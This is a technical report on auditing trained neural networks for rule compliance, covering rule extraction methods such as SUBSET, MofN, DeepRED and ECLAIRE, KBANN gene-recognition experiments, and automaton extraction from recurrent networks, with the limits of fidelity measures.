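# Auditing whether a trained network still implements the rules it was given

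## What it means for a network to implement a rule, and how rules are read back

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure usually sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The people who build or use a network often also want it to follow particular rules, such as a traffic law, an eligibility condition for a benefit, or a ban on answering certain requests. In this report, an audit checks whether a trained network's outputs still obey the rules it was given and whether its internal computation still uses them.

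The oldest tool for reading rules back is rule extraction, which derives a readable set of rules from a trained network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s. The field then shrank, possibly because neural networks had gone out of fashion, and has grown again with the recent demand for explanations of what networks do. Interpretability research on language models has also taken up much the same question, using different methods.

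### A unit as a rule

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 (it "fires") if the sum exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

A fire alarm can be modeled as a unit with two inputs, smoke and heat, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. If both inputs have a weight of 4 and the threshold is 6, either one alone gives a sum of 4 and both together give 8. The unit fires only when both are present, so it behaves as the rule "if smoke and heat, then alarm". Lowering the threshold to 2 changes the rule to "if smoke or heat, then alarm". A negative weight works as a "not". With three inputs of weight 4 and a threshold of 6, the unit fires when at least two inputs are present. This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Units naturally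 take this form, and it is more compact than using only "and" and "or", which would require listing 252 combinations to express "at least five of these ten".

Real networks stack units in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Many networks also use units whose output rises gradually with the sum instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Anyone reading such a unit as a rule must first decide how much output counts as "on".

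How far a network's weights and thresholds have moved is a poor guide to whether a rule has survived, because a small change can alter the rule and a larger one can leave it intact. If the weight on smoke rises from 4 to 6.5, smoke alone sets off the alarm and heat is no longer part of the rule. If the threshold rises from 6 to 7.5 instead, the unit behaves exactly as before.

### How a network gets its rules, and how it can lose them

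A designer can set a rule directly in the weights, as with the alarm. A trainer can instead present examples that follow the rule and leave the training procedure to find suitable weights. With a language model, a user or developer can also write the rule as an instruction in the model's input, which the existing weights then have to turn into behaviour.

Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, review 117 methods for putting formal knowledge into trainable models, nearly all of them neural networks. Some methods build the network's structure to mirror the rules. Others add a penalty during training whenever an output conflicts with a rule, and a third group converts the knowledge into lists of numbers that the network takes as input. They require the knowledge to be in a formal language and advise against free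 text, so their definition excludes the written instructions that people now give to language models.

Further training can undo a rule, however the network was given it. Training moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the error on the current examples, and an ordinary training procedure does not track which weights carry a rule. Suppose someone retrains the alarm on new data in which smoke never appears without heat. The weight on smoke can then rise past 6 without increasing the error. A training penalty offers some protection, but only on the cases that the trainer includes. With a written instruction, the wording stays the same while training alters the weights that act on it.

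Ciatto and colleagues propose a repair cycle called the "train-extract-fix-inject" loop. The developer trains the network, extracts rules from it, corrects whatever looks wrong, puts the corrected rules back into the network and trains it again. The idea is attractive, but it depends on the extracted rules describing the network accurately, and the developer has to check again after each round of training whether the correction held.

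### Three questions about one rule

Suppose the alarm also has a third sensor, which detects the flicker of flames. The given rule is still that the alarm should sound if and only if there is both smoke and heat. Suppose also that the building's records contain only quiet days, days with smoke alone, days with heat alone, and real fires, in which all three sensors were on. Training on these records could well end with a weight of 8 on flicker, weights of 0 on smoke and heat, and a threshold of 6. The resulting network would sound the alarm whenever the flicker sensor is on, regardless of the other two sensors.

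| Smoke | Heat | Flicker | Given rule | Network | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | silent | silent | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | alarm | alarm | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | alarm | silent | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | silent | alarm | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | alarm | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | alarm | no |

The outputs comply with the rule on all of the records, but on only four of the eight possible inputs. Each of the other four inputs is a violation, meaning an input on which the output breaks the given rule. A statement about compliance means little unless it specifies which inputs it covers.

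An extracted rule can agree with the network on every recorded case but disagree with it on other inputs. For example, an extraction method that works from the recorded cases might return "if smoke and heat, then alarm". That rule matches the network on every record, so an auditor who checked only the records would conclude that the network still implements the rule it was given. Over all eight inputs, however, the extracted rule again matches the network on only half.

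The network's internal computation does not use the rule, since the weights on smoke and heat are zero. In this report's terms, the network complies on the records without implementing the rule.

The answers can also differ in other ways. If the alarm has drifted to "if smoke, then alarm" and an extraction method returns exactly that, the extracted rule agrees with the network on every input, but the network still violates the given rule whenever there is smoke without heat. Conversely, an inaccurate method can return "if smoke, then alarm" from a network that complies with the given rule everywhere. A network may also use the rule on the cases an auditor examines but break it on others. For example, a network could keep the original weights of 4 and 4 but have an added maintenance switch with a weight of −8. Smoke and heat then determine the output as the rule requires while the switch is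 off, but when it is on, smoke and heat together give a sum of 0 and the alarm stays silent.

Arithmetic in language models is a less artificial case. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) describes earlier findings by Nikankin and colleagues that much of the models' performance came from a small set of units that fire for particular patterns, such as a number ending in 0 or a result within a certain range. Each unit makes some answers more likely, and their combined effect produces correct sums without a general procedure for addition. But networks can also learn a general rule. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict a grid of cells that changes step by step according to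 "exclusive or", a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gray withheld one line of the rule's table from all direct training. A two-layer transformer still recovered the missing line, and an analysis of its internal circuit confirmed that it computes the rule exactly.

Outside toy examples, nobody can check every possible input, so the way a network reaches its answers is evidence about the untested ones. If an auditor could check them all, implementation would matter mainly for predicting what further training might do. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, tests implementation by requiring a proposed rule to keep matching the model after the experimenter has disabled every component except those named in the rule. The flicker alarm fails this test because no amount of smoke and heat will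 set it off when flicker is held at 0.

### The 1995 classification

The standard vocabulary of rule extraction comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which sorts methods partly by how much of the network's interior they use.

- Decompositional extraction reads rules from the weights of individual units and joins them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs.
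- Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a closed box and learns rules from its answers to queries, as the program TREPAN does when it grows a decision tree.
- Eclectic extraction also learns rules from answers to queries, with help from the network's internal states.

The simplest form of decompositional extraction tries combinations of a unit's inputs, smallest first, and records each one that is enough to make the unit fire. For the original alarm, it would try smoke, then heat, then both together, and record only the pair. A unit with n on-off inputs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, over a million for twenty inputs, so practical methods limit the number of conditions or, like the MofN algorithm, look for M-of-N rules.

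The decompositional approach also assumes, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out, that each unit is either on or off and stands for something meaningful, whereas networks tend to spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts. An auditor may therefore learn little from a correct rule about a single unit. Pedagogical methods avoid this problem and work on any kind of model, but their rules depend on the queries used. Ciatto and colleagues count 132 extraction methods and class nearly half as pedagogical. They drop the eclectic category and call a method decompositional if it uses the model's internals at all.

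### Judging the extracted rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules. Accuracy is the share of unseen cases that the rules get right. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Consistency asks whether rules extracted after different training runs classify new cases alike, and comprehensibility usually comes down to a count of the rules and of the conditions in each. For extracted rules R, a network N and a set of test inputs X,

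fidelity = (number of inputs x in X for which R(x) = N(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in X).

Put the correct answer in place of N(x) and the same formula gives accuracy.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the network makes mistakes, as Zhou argued in 2004 and Bewley argues again in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*. Suppose a network that answers yes or no is wrong on 5 of 100 cases. Rules that are always right have 100% accuracy but 95% fidelity, while rules that copy the network exactly have 95% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Zhou advises picking one goal and dropping the other. Someone who wants to replace the network should pick accuracy, but an auditor should pick fidelity because, as Bewley observes, rules that outperform the network can hide its limitations.

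As the alarm example shows, a fidelity figure depends on X. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from the much stronger demand that a surrogate, the simpler model that stands in for the network, give the same answer on every input in the domain. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows how hard it can be to confirm even a single rule for every input. A rule there has the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input meets condition φ, the output must meet condition ψ. For common types of network, deciding whether such a rule holds for all inputs is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of establishing that none exists can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

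This is why Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, called extraction only "about half-way to software verification". Extraction gives the auditor readable rules to compare with the specification, but it does not prove that the network behaves as those rules describe.

### Where extraction stands, and what has joined it

Most of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed suit networks with at most three hidden layers, and Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for only 27 of the 132 they reviewed. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), decompositional methods typically still work only on very small networks. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which extracts compact rules for small devices, uses the older division of methods into pedagogical and decompositional. Researchers have also begun to extract rules from parts of language models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions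 of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) works on attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and reports that fairly simple rules approximate some features reasonably well while others resist concise description.

For language models, researchers more often use probes and interventions. Both work on activations, the numbers that parts of a network produce for a given input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from these activations. An intervention changes activations while the network runs, to see how the output changes. In a common version, called activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose the flicker alarm had a hidden unit that computed "smoke and heat" but had an outgoing weight of zero. A probe would find the rule there every time, but switching the unit on or off would not change the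 output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns more generally that a probe can be highly accurate about information the model never uses. For an audit, interventions test more directly whether the network implements a rule. They are also used in causal abstraction, which compares a network's internal steps with those of a simpler program. However, patching results can vary with the choice of prompts and the measure of success, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes, and a patch may also activate a circuit that is normally dormant.

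## A gene-recognition network given textbook rules

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin, built networks whose starting weights encoded rules from the biology literature. They trained these networks on DNA sequences and then extracted rules from the trained weights. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), they aimed to improve the biology rules rather than audit the networks. But the rules from before and after training are both written out, so a reader can compare them line by line.

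### The given rules

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds and starts reading a gene. DNA is written as a string of the letters A, G, T and C, and biologists number the positions from the point where reading starts, so position −37 is 37 letters before that point.

The network was given 14 rules. A sequence is a promoter if it has both "contact" and "conformation". Contact requires a match in each of two binding regions, minus-35 and minus-10. Conformation requires the twist of the DNA helix to bring the two regions into line. Minus-35, minus-10 and conformation each have four alternative letter patterns. One minus-35 pattern is CTTGAC starting at position −37, and all six letters must match.

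The patterns come from published consensus sequences, which list the most probable letter at each position. No letter appears in every promoter, and even the well-conserved ones in the minus-10 region each appear in only about 85% of promoters. If three such letters varied independently, all three would appear in about 61% of promoters, and the rules require around a dozen exact matches. Towell and Shavlik had 106 example sequences, 53 of them promoters. The rules classified every sequence as a non-promoter, so their accuracy was 50%.

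### From rules to weights

A program called KBANN turns the rules into a network. It creates a unit for each term in the rules and uses large weights to connect that unit to whatever the term depends on, much like the smoke-and-heat alarm in the previous section. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and puts an "or" unit above them. The four minus-35 patterns become four units that each fire on a full match, plus a minus-35 unit that fires when any of the four does.

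The network has 228 input units, which encode 57 letters of DNA with four units for each position. KBANN adds many low-weight links that correspond to nothing in the rules, so that training can bring in letters the rules left out. The promoter network has about 3,000 links. According to Towell and Shavlik's earlier conference paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, KBANN sets the weights so that the untrained network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. The network therefore needs no audit before training.

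Training then adjusts the weights by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how much each weight contributes to the error and changing it accordingly. Because the starting network rejects every promoter, training can reduce the error on promoters only by making the conditions easier to meet.

### SUBSET and MofN

Towell and Shavlik compared two ways of reading the trained network. SUBSET, their version of the best published method of the time, applies the combination search from the previous section to each unit and stops after finding a fixed number of combinations. It first collects sets of positive links that exceed the threshold, then looks for negative links strong enough to cancel each set. Its output is repetitive. For a unit with equal positive links from B, C and D and an equally strong negative link from E, SUBSET can return four separate rules that together mean "at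 least three of B, C, D and not-E".

MofN looks for that shorter form directly. The conference paper illustrates it with a unit that has seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and those from B, D, E and G have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.

1. MofN groups links with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two lie within 0.25 of each other. Here it finds one group of three and one of four.
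2. It replaces each weight with the average for its group, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. It deletes groups that cannot affect whether the unit fires. The four light links add at most 4.4. With one heavy link on, the sum reaches at most 10.5, which is too little. With two heavy links on, it is already 12.2. The light links never decide the matter, so they go.
4. It freezes the weights and retrains the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units fire. This example does not need it.
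5. It writes each unit as a rule. Here, the unit fires if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. It removes the arithmetic where it can, which leaves "2 of {A, C, F}".

Any threshold between 10.5 and 12.2 gives the same result. But at 10.3, one heavy link and all four light ones would be enough, so the rule would need a second clause to cover that case. MofN keeps the weighted sum when removing it would turn one rule into more than five.

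Steps 3 and 4 matter most to an auditor. When arithmetic alone cannot settle whether a group affects the receiving unit, MofN runs the training examples through the network, sets the group's contribution to zero, and keeps the group only if this switches the unit on or off for at least one example. This is a sensible intervention, in the previous section's sense, but it covers only the training examples, so the alarm's maintenance switch would be missing from the extracted rules if it had never been on in the training data.

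Step 4 uses what Towell and Shavlik describe as ordinary backpropagation to bring the error rate back down after the first three steps have disturbed the network. It therefore appears to train the network toward the correct labels, even where the original network answered differently. Step 5 then describes the adjusted network exactly, but that network may no longer behave like the one the auditor asked about.

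### What training did to the promoter rules

To get a rule set for people to inspect, Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all 106 examples and ran MofN on it. The program returned nine rules. In the table, a dash in a pattern stands for any letter.

| Given rules | Rules extracted after training |
|---|---|
| Promoter if minus-35, minus-10 and conformation | Promoter if minus-35 and minus-10 |
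| Conformation: any of four patterns | No rule |
| Minus-35: all six letters of CTTGAC | Minus-35: at least three of the five letters in C-TGAC |
| Minus-35: all five letters of TTG-CA | Unchanged |
| Minus-10: exact patterns such as TATAAT | Minus-10: mostly weighted counts of matching letters, some of which count against |

After training, conformation is gone from the rules. Most of the other patterns now require only partial matches instead of exact ones, although one minus-35 pattern is unchanged. Training also added prohibitions that the given rules did not contain. In one of the minus-10 rules, a T at a certain position is strong evidence for a promoter, while a C or G there rules out a match.

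SUBSET, like MofN, extracted no conformation rule from the trained network. EITHER, a program that edits rules directly without a network, also dropped the conformation rules, and another program, LINUS, seldom used them. Towell and Shavlik take this agreement as biological evidence that letters outside the two binding regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggested. It is weaker evidence that the network stopped using conformation. EITHER and LINUS did not analyze the network, so their results show only that the data gave training little reason to keep the rules. The claim that this network dropped them rests on SUBSET and MofN, which rely on the same assumptions about how to read a unit. Forcing the conformation unit on and off in the trained network and counting how many answers changed would have tested the claim directly, but the paper reports no such test.

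Losing the rule was an improvement here because the textbook rules missed every promoter. If the rule had been a legal requirement, the same extracted rules would have been evidence of a serious failure. Extraction can reveal the change, but a person has to decide whether the old rule or the new data should take precedence.

### How the rules compare in size and accuracy

The second problem in the main experiments was recognizing splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. The network has to sort 60-letter sequences into two types of boundary or neither. Towell and Shavlik had 3,190 examples and drew 1,000 at random to save computing time. The 21 given rules, taken from biology textbooks, classified 61% correctly, again mostly by labeling sequences "neither".

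The experiments on both problems used ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation. Each repetition splits the examples into ten parts and trains ten networks, holding out a different part for testing each time and training on the other nine. Every repetition uses new splits, so each problem yields 100 trained networks.

SUBSET extracted an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions, more than most people would want to check by hand. MofN's results were excellent by the field's usual standards. Its sets had fewer rules than the networks were given, with about as many conditions. They were also more accurate than SUBSET's on unseen examples, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the networks.

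### Agreement where the network is wrong

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity separately for the training examples that the network got right and those it got wrong. Many later papers omit this breakdown.

| Problem | Method | Overall agreement | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
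| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% (as printed) | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The last row contains an error. An overall rate is a weighted average of its two parts, so it cannot be 99% when the parts are 0.98 and 0.10.

The three rounded figures in the splice-junction row for MofN together imply that the networks were wrong on roughly 3% of their training examples, or about 28 out of 900. The extracted rules reproduced about nine of those errors and gave a different answer on the other nineteen. They also disagreed with the network on about 44 examples that it had classified correctly. An auditor who used the rules to predict the network's errors would therefore expect about 44 errors that the network does not make, and would mispredict its answer on about two-thirds of the errors it does make.

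"Wrong" here means different from the correct label, since the biology rules given to the network were poor. In an audit against a rule that has authority, such as a traffic law, the rule determines the correct answer, so the network's wrong answers are violations. The auditor is looking for the inputs that produce these violations, but the extracted rules are least reliable on those inputs.

A high overall agreement rate is weak evidence that the rules reproduce the network's errors. If a network is right 97% of the time, a rule set that is always right agrees with it 97% of the time, more than MofN's 93%, yet reproduces none of its errors. SUBSET did worse overall but reproduced a larger share of the networks' errors on both problems, though some of that agreement may be chance, since its rules made more mistakes of their own. All these figures come from training examples, so they don't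 show how well the rules reproduce the network's errors on new sequences, where it makes more of them.

### Why extracted rules can beat the network

On splice junctions, the MofN rules made slightly fewer errors on unseen examples than the networks they were extracted from, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experiments on promoters had given the same result. Towell and Shavlik attributed this to overfitting. A network with thousands of links can fit chance patterns in its training examples, often through many low-weight links, which MofN deletes. When the researchers changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the promoter networks improved and the rules lost their advantage. The gap between scores on training and unseen examples was also smaller for the rules than for the networks.

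Extracted rules that are more accurate than the network are useful to someone who wants good rules, but they can mislead an auditor. The clearest evidence comes from Towell and Shavlik's tests on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial puzzles with 432 possible cases and a known correct rule for each puzzle. They gave KBANN versions of the correct rule with conditions missing, added or swapped, then gradually enlarged the training set until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 cases correctly. With seven of the twenty kinds of damage, the network could not learn even its training examples. In twelve of the other thirteen, MofN's rules became fully correct on fewer examples than the network needed.

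At one stage, therefore, MofN extracted rules that were right on every case from a network that was right on all its training examples but wrong on some other cases. An auditor who extracted rules at that point would have found that they matched the specification and would have passed a network that violated it, because MofN had corrected the rule in its description of the network without changing the network itself.

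Where a network is wrong, extracted rules cannot be both accurate and faithful to it. Zhou therefore distinguishes two kinds of rule extraction in *Rule Extraction* (2004): rule extraction "using" neural networks, where the network is only a tool for finding accurate rules, and rule extraction "for" neural networks, which aims to understand a particular network.

An audit aims to understand a network, which is not the main aim of KBANN and MofN. Zhou recommends choosing fidelity for this purpose, but that does not fully solve the auditor's problem. Fidelity is usually defined as the overall rate at which the extracted rules agree with the network, and when the network is accurate, most of the cases counted are ones it answered correctly. Towell and Shavlik's 1993 results are more informative because they report agreement separately for the network's correct and incorrect answers.

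### Two assumptions behind the reading

SUBSET and MofN both assume that every unit in the trained network is almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training does not change what each unit means. The conference paper says that examination of trained networks "validates both" assumptions but gives no measurements. The 1993 paper makes a weaker claim, that the meanings are "usually" quite stable.

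*Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) gives some reason to doubt the assumption that units end up near on or off. The given splice-junction rules lacked some intermediate terms that the task needs, so the researchers added hidden units with no assigned meaning, each taking a stretch of 20 letters as input. Units that KBANN had built from rules almost always ended up near on or off. The added units did so less reliably, and the researchers sometimes had to force them to by making their response steeper during training. That is reasonable when the goal is a readable rule set, but an auditor can't do the same to a finished network without changing the network being audited.

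Checking whether units have kept their meaning is harder. The name "minus-35" on an extracted rule comes from the given rules, and nothing in MofN tests whether it still fits. With promoters, a reader can judge, because the units read the DNA letters directly and the extracted patterns still resemble the original ones. A reader can't check a unit several layers up this way. Towell and Shavlik warn that when the given rules lack a term the task needs, training often repurposes an existing unit to represent it, which can greatly change the unit's meaning. They suggest that a program should flag such rules for review. The later section on driving networks describes concepts that changed in this way while the outputs still looked lawful.

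The conference paper also states that MofN works only on networks that started from rules, because networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. Nearly all networks in use today start from random weights.

### Deeper networks

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) was the first serious attempt to extend this kind of extraction to networks with several hidden layers. It uses decision trees, which classify by applying a sequence of simple tests. The program first grows a tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", it grows another tree that predicts the condition from the layer before, and so on down to the inputs. It then substitutes the trees' rules into one another until they refer only to inputs.

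DeepRED had one impressive success, on a hand-built network that computes the parity of eight inputs (whether an odd number of them are on). Using 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it recovered rules that matched the network on all 256. A tree learned only from the network's outputs did no better than chance, so looking inside the network helped. But the rules contained 1,024 conditions, even though parity can be defined in one sentence. Across all five test networks, about 46% of the runs ended early because they exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. The largest network had 784 inputs and only 15 hidden units.

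*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) explains that DeepRED's rules multiply because it replaces each condition in a rule separately. If a rule has three conditions and each has ten possible replacements, the result is 1,000 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. The paper's program, ECLAIRE, replaces the whole "if" part of a rule at once, so the rule counts add instead of multiplying. Its running time is manageable, growing with the number of layers and, in the version tested, with the cube of the number of examples.

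They also ran a pedagogical, or closed-box, method. Comparing the two shows what access to the interior was worth.

| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity and rules | Closed box: fidelity and rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Exclusive or" of two among ten inputs | 91.4%, 87 rules | 53%, 1 rule |
| Breast cancer subtype | 94.7%, 48 rules | 93%, 22 rules |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
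| Recognizing 26 letters | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

Using the network's interior was decisive on the artificial task. On particle detection it gained half a percentage point but produced ten times as many rules, and on letters it did worse than treating the network as a closed box. The table gives fidelity only as an overall rate, so readers cannot tell from it how often the rules reproduce the network's errors. ECLAIRE also learns its rules from activations recorded on training examples, without reading the weights. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it decompositional, but in the 1995 terminology it seems closer to eclectic. Both they and Zilke and colleagues classify MofN itself as eclectic.

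Odense (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, returned to M-of-N rules and searched each layer of several deep networks for the best trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In the final layer, rules using as few as 3 of 128 units often exceeded 99% accuracy. In the internal layers, often no rule was both simple and accurate, and the paper concludes that extraction as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic "may be impossible".

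The program in *NEUROLOGIC* picks one layer instead of rewriting rules layer by layer. It finds the units in that layer whose activation best separates each class from the others, and builds rules from conditions of the form "this unit is above its threshold". This let it handle DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, on the task of sorting tweets into four emotions. Rules over the last layer scored 80.58% accuracy, against 80.59% for the model. Similar accuracy does not establish fidelity, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of tweets could in principle disagree on nearly 39% of them. The rules also describe units, and an auditor needs to know what those units respond to. When *NEUROLOGIC* translated the rules for "sadness" into words, the result scored 0.499 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with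 0.297 for a plain dictionary of emotion words.

Another response is to build networks that translate exactly into logical formulas. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, restricts every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and each unit's output to the range from 0 to 1. Some units then compute a logical operation exactly. In Łukasiewicz logic, where statements can be partly true, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1). A unit computes this by adding two inputs, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. If every unit has such a form, the whole network is equivalent to a logical formula, and fidelity is 100% by construction.

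Across six datasets and three training methods, only one formula came out fully exact. That formula, for the third MONK's problem, reached 97.2% accuracy in one trial, but the ten trials averaged 71.4%. On the first MONK's problem, the best of the three methods averaged 60%. Towell and Shavlik mention a 1991 comparison in which nine of 23 learning programs solved that problem completely with the same number of training examples. The approach also doesn't help an auditor examine an ordinary network, because rounding the network's weights to −1, 0 and 1 would change its behavior.

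## Recurrent networks given the rules of a formal language

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas Towell and Shavlik's promoter network takes in all 57 letters of DNA at once. After each symbol, the recurrent network computes a new state, a list of numbers, from the previous state and that symbol. The state is its only memory of what came before. An output unit turns the final state into an answer, such as "accept" or "reject".

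In the 1990s, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles ran KBANN-style experiments on recurrent networks. They set rules in the weights, trained the network and read the rules back out. Their rules defined formal languages, which are sets of strings. The rules determine whether a string of any length belongs to the set, so an auditor always knows what the network should have done.

### A rule as a finite automaton

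A finite automaton also reads a string symbol by symbol, but it has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state. The automaton below accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 0s in a row. It starts in state A.

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the last symbol was not 0 | go to B | stay in A | accept |
| B: the last symbol was a single 0 | go to C | go to A | accept |
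| C: two 0s in a row have appeared | stay in C | stay in C | reject |

On the string 0101, the automaton moves through states B, A, B and back to A, so it accepts. On 1001, it moves through A, B and C, where it stays, so it rejects.

Each entry in the table is a rule, such as "in state B, on reading 0, go to C". For any language that a finite automaton can recognize, the automaton with the fewest states is unique except for the names of its states. An auditor can therefore reduce the given automaton and the extracted one to their smallest forms and compare them entry by entry.

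### Setting the table in the weights

Omlin and Giles used "second-order" networks, in which each weight belongs to a state unit paired with an input symbol. Giles and Omlin point out in *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks* (1992) that this makes it straightforward to map rules into weights. In the simplest scheme, each automaton state gets its own unit. To encode "in B, on reading 0, go to C", the designer sets the weight from the pair (B, 0) to C at a positive number H, and the weight from the same pair to B at −H. Every unit also has a constant input of −H/2. When B is on and the network reads a 0, C comes on and B goes off.

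The size of H determines how long the rule holds. While the network reads a run of 1s, the new value of unit C is σ(H·C − H/2), where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With H = 6, a unit that starts at 1 settles near 0.93 and one that starts at 0 settles near 0.07, however long the run. With H = 2, the two values are already 0.56 and 0.44 after three 1s and keep converging on 0.5. The threshold is H = 4. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so when H is below 4, every step brings the two values closer together.

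Omlin and Giles (1996) warn that the states a network learns can deteriorate on long strings. Training could therefore preserve the sign of every weight and still reduce the string length up to which the network reliably follows the rule. An auditor who tests only strings of the lengths used in training would miss this.

### Which rules survived training

*Rule revision with recurrent neural networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes the experiment closest to an audit. Omlin and Giles generated a random grammar, so they knew the true rules. They inserted both correct and incorrect rules into a network and trained it to recognize the grammar's strings. They then extracted an automaton from the trained network and compared its rules with the inserted ones. Training had preserved the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones. *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules* (Giles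 and Omlin, 1993) reports the same pattern, with training correcting the rules that were inconsistent with the data. Inserted rules also speed up learning. In *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints* (Omlin and Giles, 1992), even weak hints cut training time by about a factor of ten.

This design is better than the promoter study's for judging what training does to rules, because the researchers knew which of the inserted rules were right. But the training data supported the correct rules, so the result gives little evidence about what happens to a correct rule that no training string uses, such as "in B, on reading 0, go to C" when no string contains 00. The finding that a rule survived also depends on the extraction step, which was already in dispute.

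### Turning a continuous state into a finite one

A network's state can take a vast number of values, while an automaton has only a few states, so extracting an automaton requires grouping the network's states. The method in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) works as follows.

1. Divide each unit's range into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of possible states into q^N boxes.
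2. Start from the network's initial state, feed in each possible symbol and note which box the new state falls in.
3. Do the same from each newly reached box, using the first network state that landed there, until no new boxes appear.
4. Treat each box as one automaton state, labeled "accept" or "reject" according to that first network state, and reduce the result to its smallest form.

A single network state represents every point in its box. If the network accepts from some points in a box and rejects from others, the automaton records only the result for the point reached first. A larger q may separate these points, so different values of q can yield different automata from the same network. Omlin and Giles acknowledge this and recommend the smallest automaton consistent with the training set. In practice, the researcher starts with q = 2 and raises it until the automaton classifies every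 training string correctly.

That is a poor stopping rule for an audit, because it compares the automaton with the training labels rather than the network's outputs. If the network breaks its rule only on strings outside the training set, the procedure can stop at an automaton that matches the given rule, even though a finer grouping might have revealed the violation. Extracted automata have sometimes classified new strings better than their networks did, as MofN's rules did. An auditor learns more by continuing to raise q and checking whether the automata all reduce to the same smallest form. If they do, the result at least does not depend on one choice of grouping.

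### Kolen's objection

John Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1994), objected to grouping by position itself, whatever the choice of q. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Grouping by position assumes that nearby points will behave alike. Kolen described a three-unit network for which this is false. He started it from a thousand points in a ball of radius 0.01, all of which gave the same output at first. By step 17 some gave one output and some the other, and by step 50 they had spread across the whole region in which the network moves. In such a network, using smaller boxes only delays the problem.

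Kolen also described a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer records at regular intervals whether the point is on the right or the left, producing a run of r's and then a run of l's of nearly the same length. Taken over many points with different speeds, these sequences form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because that requires counting the r's without an upper limit. The language is context-free, one level up in the standard ranking of languages by the power of the machine needed to recognize them. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language moves up another level, although the motion is the same. Kolen concluded that the "researcher's bias" determines whether such a system is equivalent to a finite automaton.

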